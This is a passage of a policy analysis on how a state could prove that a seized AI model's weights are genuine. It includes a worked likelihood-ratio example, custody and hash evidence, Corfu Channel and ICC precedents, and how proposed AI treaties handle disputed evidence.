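A laboratory cannot claim that Part 4 of ISO 21043 requires its particular scale of ratios, because DIN's contents list places the likelihood ratio and the example opinion scales in annexes that are only informative. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) does call the likelihood ratio the logically correct framework. It also calls for validating methods under the conditions of real casework. Nobody can yet do that properly for seized models, because there have been no public cases, so precise ratios would be misleading. The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* notes that both ENFSI and the British forensic regulator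 accept a range, such as "between 10 and 100 times", or an equivalent phrase.

### Genuine, altered or fabricated

Other governments could consider three explanations for A's files. The model may be genuine, meaning the company made it and nobody has changed it. A may have altered the company's model after capturing it. Or somebody may have fabricated the model before the supposed capture, then planted it on the company's server or only pretended to find it there.

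A found that the custody log has no unexplained gaps and that the files still match the hash A timestamped on the night of the capture. The files also match a hash that the company deposited four months earlier. The company had not reported the training run, but its storage system had deposited the hash automatically.

All the figures below are illustrative. They start with a government that thinks the model is as likely as not to be genuine.

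| | Genuine | Altered after capture | Fabricated before capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of an intact log | 95% | 2% | 95% |
| Probability after the log | 62.2% | 0.5% | 37.3% |
| Chance of a match with the deposit | 20% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Probability after both findings | 99.7% | Less than 0.001% | 0.3% |

To update the probabilities, the government multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the finding under that explanation, then divides by the total. For the log, this gives

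0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475

0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004

0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285

The total is 0.764, so the probability that the model is genuine becomes 0.475 ÷ 0.764, or 62.2%.

The intact log nearly rules out alteration after capture. If the weights had been altered then, the chance of an intact log would be only 2%, which allows for a change in the minutes before the first hash or an entire intelligence service falsifying its records. But a forger who had prepared the model beforehand would have no reason to keep a bad log. The probability of fabrication therefore rises from 30% to 37%, because the log has made another explanation much less likely.

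The match with the deposit is evidence that the file was neither altered nor forged. An altered file would have a different hash, and a forged one would match only if somebody had secretly added its hash to the company's deposits months earlier. Even a genuine model has only a 20% chance of matching, because a company hiding a training run would usually avoid depositing its hashes.

The next table gives the likelihood ratios, with the descriptions from ENFSI's sample scale.

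| Finding | Genuine compared with altered | Genuine compared with fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Intact log | 47.5 (moderate support) | 1 (no help) |
| Match with the deposit | 2,000 (strong support) | 200 (moderately strong support) |
| Both | 95,000 (very strong support) | 200 (moderately strong support) |

The last row is the product of the first two, which is valid only if the findings are independent under each explanation. They would not be independent if, for example, the same intruder could falsify both the log and the deposit.

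A more suspicious government might start with a 90% probability of fabrication and 5% for each of the others. The log would raise its probability that the model is genuine only from 5% to 5.3%. The match would then raise it to about 92%. If there were no match, the first government would end up at about 57%, slightly lower than after the log alone.

The result depends heavily on the security of the deposit system. If A's agents had been inside the company's network for months, the chance that they had planted the hash might be 5% instead of 0.1%. The ratio between genuine and fabricated would fall from 200 to 4, which is weak support on ENFSI's scale, and the first government's final probability would fall to 87%. A would gain more by proving that its agents could not have reached the deposit system than by perfecting its custody log.

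A likelihood ratio also does not account for explanations that the examiners left out, such as the possibility that the company deposited the hash of a model it had obtained from a developer in a third country.

### The same file by three routes

In an agreed inspection, A could obtain all eight documents. Staff from both states could sign the capture report and the hash list, which would make it hard for B to deny that the files came from the company. The companion material would probably be the weakest part, because the company might have deleted its training logs and earlier checkpoints before the inspectors arrived. A could still defend the conclusion that the company held this undeclared model on the day of the inspection and that nobody has changed the copy since. It could not say that the company had trained the model without those records or other evidence of training. This gap would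 matter less if the agreement also required companies to declare large models they obtain from others.

After a covert seizure, the evidence file would have no neutral witness and no signature from B. The capture report to B would omit the method of entry, and agents in a hurry might have copied few of the training records. If A also had no evidence that the files came from the company, it could show only that it had held these exact files since the night of the timestamp and that they contained a model with certain abilities. That might justify a request for an inspection, but not a public statement that B had broken the agreement. If a seized file matched the deposited hash, A could say that the company had possessed that exact file four months before the capture, and B would have to explain why.

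An interception would leave the most gaps in the evidence file. A would have only the companion files that happened to cross the network, and no listing of the folders they came from. A might also have to leave the recording device's location out of the capture report to conceal it.

If the recording missed some packets, hashes of individual tensors could still link the model to the company's deposits. If the gaps affected 12 of the model's 1,000 tensors, for example, the other 988 could still match, and A could say that the company had held nearly all these weights before the transfer. Without any match, A could defend only the claim that a model with these contents, apart from the gaps, had passed between two machines. If the traffic was encrypted and A had no key, A would have no model to show.

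### How international courts would weigh the file

International courts rarely exclude evidence outright, so most disputes are about how much weight it deserves. *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (ICJ, 1949) concerned mines that damaged two British destroyers off Albania. Albania suggested that somebody had laid the mines after the ships were hit and before the British navy swept the channel three weeks later. A state accused over a model could similarly say that somebody had planted it just before the capture.

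The court called Albania's suggestion "too improbable to be accepted". Albania had offered no evidence for it, and the damage to the ships matched the type of mine that the navy found. Earlier sweeps had also found the channel clear, so Albania's version required at least two other similar mines to have been there. The damaged ships gave Britain evidence from before the disputed search, as an earlier hash deposit would for A.

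The court was stricter about who had laid the mines. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav ships, and Britain argued that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia. The judges found that the evidence fell short of the certainty required for such a grave charge, and they treated what the officer had heard from others as mere allegation. But they held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. A could likewise prove that the company had a forbidden model and still fail to prove that B's government had ordered it.

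Because Albania controlled the coast, the court let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence, provided that it left no room for reasonable doubt. But Albania's control did not shift the burden of proof. Court-appointed experts tested whether Albanian lookouts could have missed the minelaying. They sent a blacked-out ship past a lookout point on a moonless night, with experts from both sides present, and could see and hear it. A similar joint test of a disputed model would probably persuade other governments more than a report from A's own laboratory.

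Britain refused to give the court certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges did not count this against it. This offers some reassurance to a state that wants to protect its agents, but the orders concerned the purpose of the ships' voyage, not how Britain had found the mines. A court might therefore be less tolerant of secrecy about how a state captured a model.

Britain also argued that it had swept the channel to secure evidence before anyone could remove it. The ICJ rejected this defence, partly because such a right would mostly serve powerful states, but the ruling itself was Albania's only remedy for the sweep. *Two Shades of Impunity* warns that always accepting unlawfully obtained evidence is dangerous, because powerful states can break the law more easily, but calls automatic exclusion utopian.

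The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals and not states, has a written test for evidence obtained by violating its statute or internationally recognised human rights. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) explains that the court excludes such evidence if the violation casts substantial doubt on the evidence's reliability, or if admitting it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings. In the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, judges admitted documents that Congolese authorities had seized from a house in Beni, although the search had breached the right to privacy.

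Breaking into B's network might violate only B's sovereignty, in which case the test would not apply. If it did apply, reliability would be a bigger problem than it was in Beni, because agents who can copy files from a server can often add files to it too.

Dashti also proposes how the court should handle claims that digital evidence is an AI-generated fake. The side presenting the evidence first explains where it came from and how it was preserved. The other side must then give a concrete reason for doubt, but need not prove the evidence false. The judges order a closer examination only after that, in proportion to how much the evidence matters. The court should not reject an objection as too vague if the side presenting the evidence controls the material needed to make the objection specific. These rules would suit A and B quite well, even without a court, if they could agree on who would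 act as judge.

### What the proposed AI agreements say about disputed evidence

Proposals for AI agreements cover detecting violations much more thoroughly than proving them to a state that denies them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections of suspected sites, and four include human intelligence and interviews. None of the measures it compares is a procedure for authenticating a captured file, although four proposals include cryptographic proof of training, which could help. Dispute resolution is outside the paper's scope.

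The draft by Scher and colleagues, one of the eight, is detailed enough to apply to A's case. It allows states to use cyber capabilities to monitor each other within the limits of international law, so A and B could argue about whether stealing the weights was permitted. Inspectors at a reported training run may not take data away, but the state must give checkpoints to the agreement's technical body on request. If B had reported the run, the technical body could have obtained a well-documented copy without any seizure.

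If A complained of a suspected violation, B would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. A could then ask the agreement's Executive Council for a challenge inspection. If the council approved, B would have 24 hours to give access to inspectors whom both states had accepted. But the council acts only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. If A and B were those two countries, B could veto the inspection and probably any finding against itself.

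The draft would still let A take "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, when there is "credible evidence" of a forbidden project. The articles on intelligence, disputes and protective actions do not say how to authenticate that evidence. The council reviews an action only after the state has taken it. In the worst case, A could attack B's data centre because of a model that no outsider had examined.

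*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests international search warrants for files and computers, which would give investigators a lawful way to collect evidence. It cites the challenge inspections in the chemical weapons treaty, which no state may refuse, but notes that no state has ever used them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses chain of custody, but for AI chips, whose owners and locations inspectors would check from manufacture to destruction.

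*From Particles to Policy* (2026) proposes a way to handle false accusations under agreements on cooling the planet by releasing reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In its example, one state falsely blames another's releases for a drought. Investigators would first measure whether the accused state had exceeded its agreed effect on the climate. If it had not, the claim would fail, whether or not there had been a drought. If it had, tags in the particles would identify who had released them.

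An AI agreement could similarly base accusations on deposited hashes and chip records before considering what a captured model can do. It could also specify which documents an accuser must produce, which laboratories will test the model, how long the accused state has to examine the file, and what other governments may conclude if it refuses. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can leave any tag out of a model's weights.
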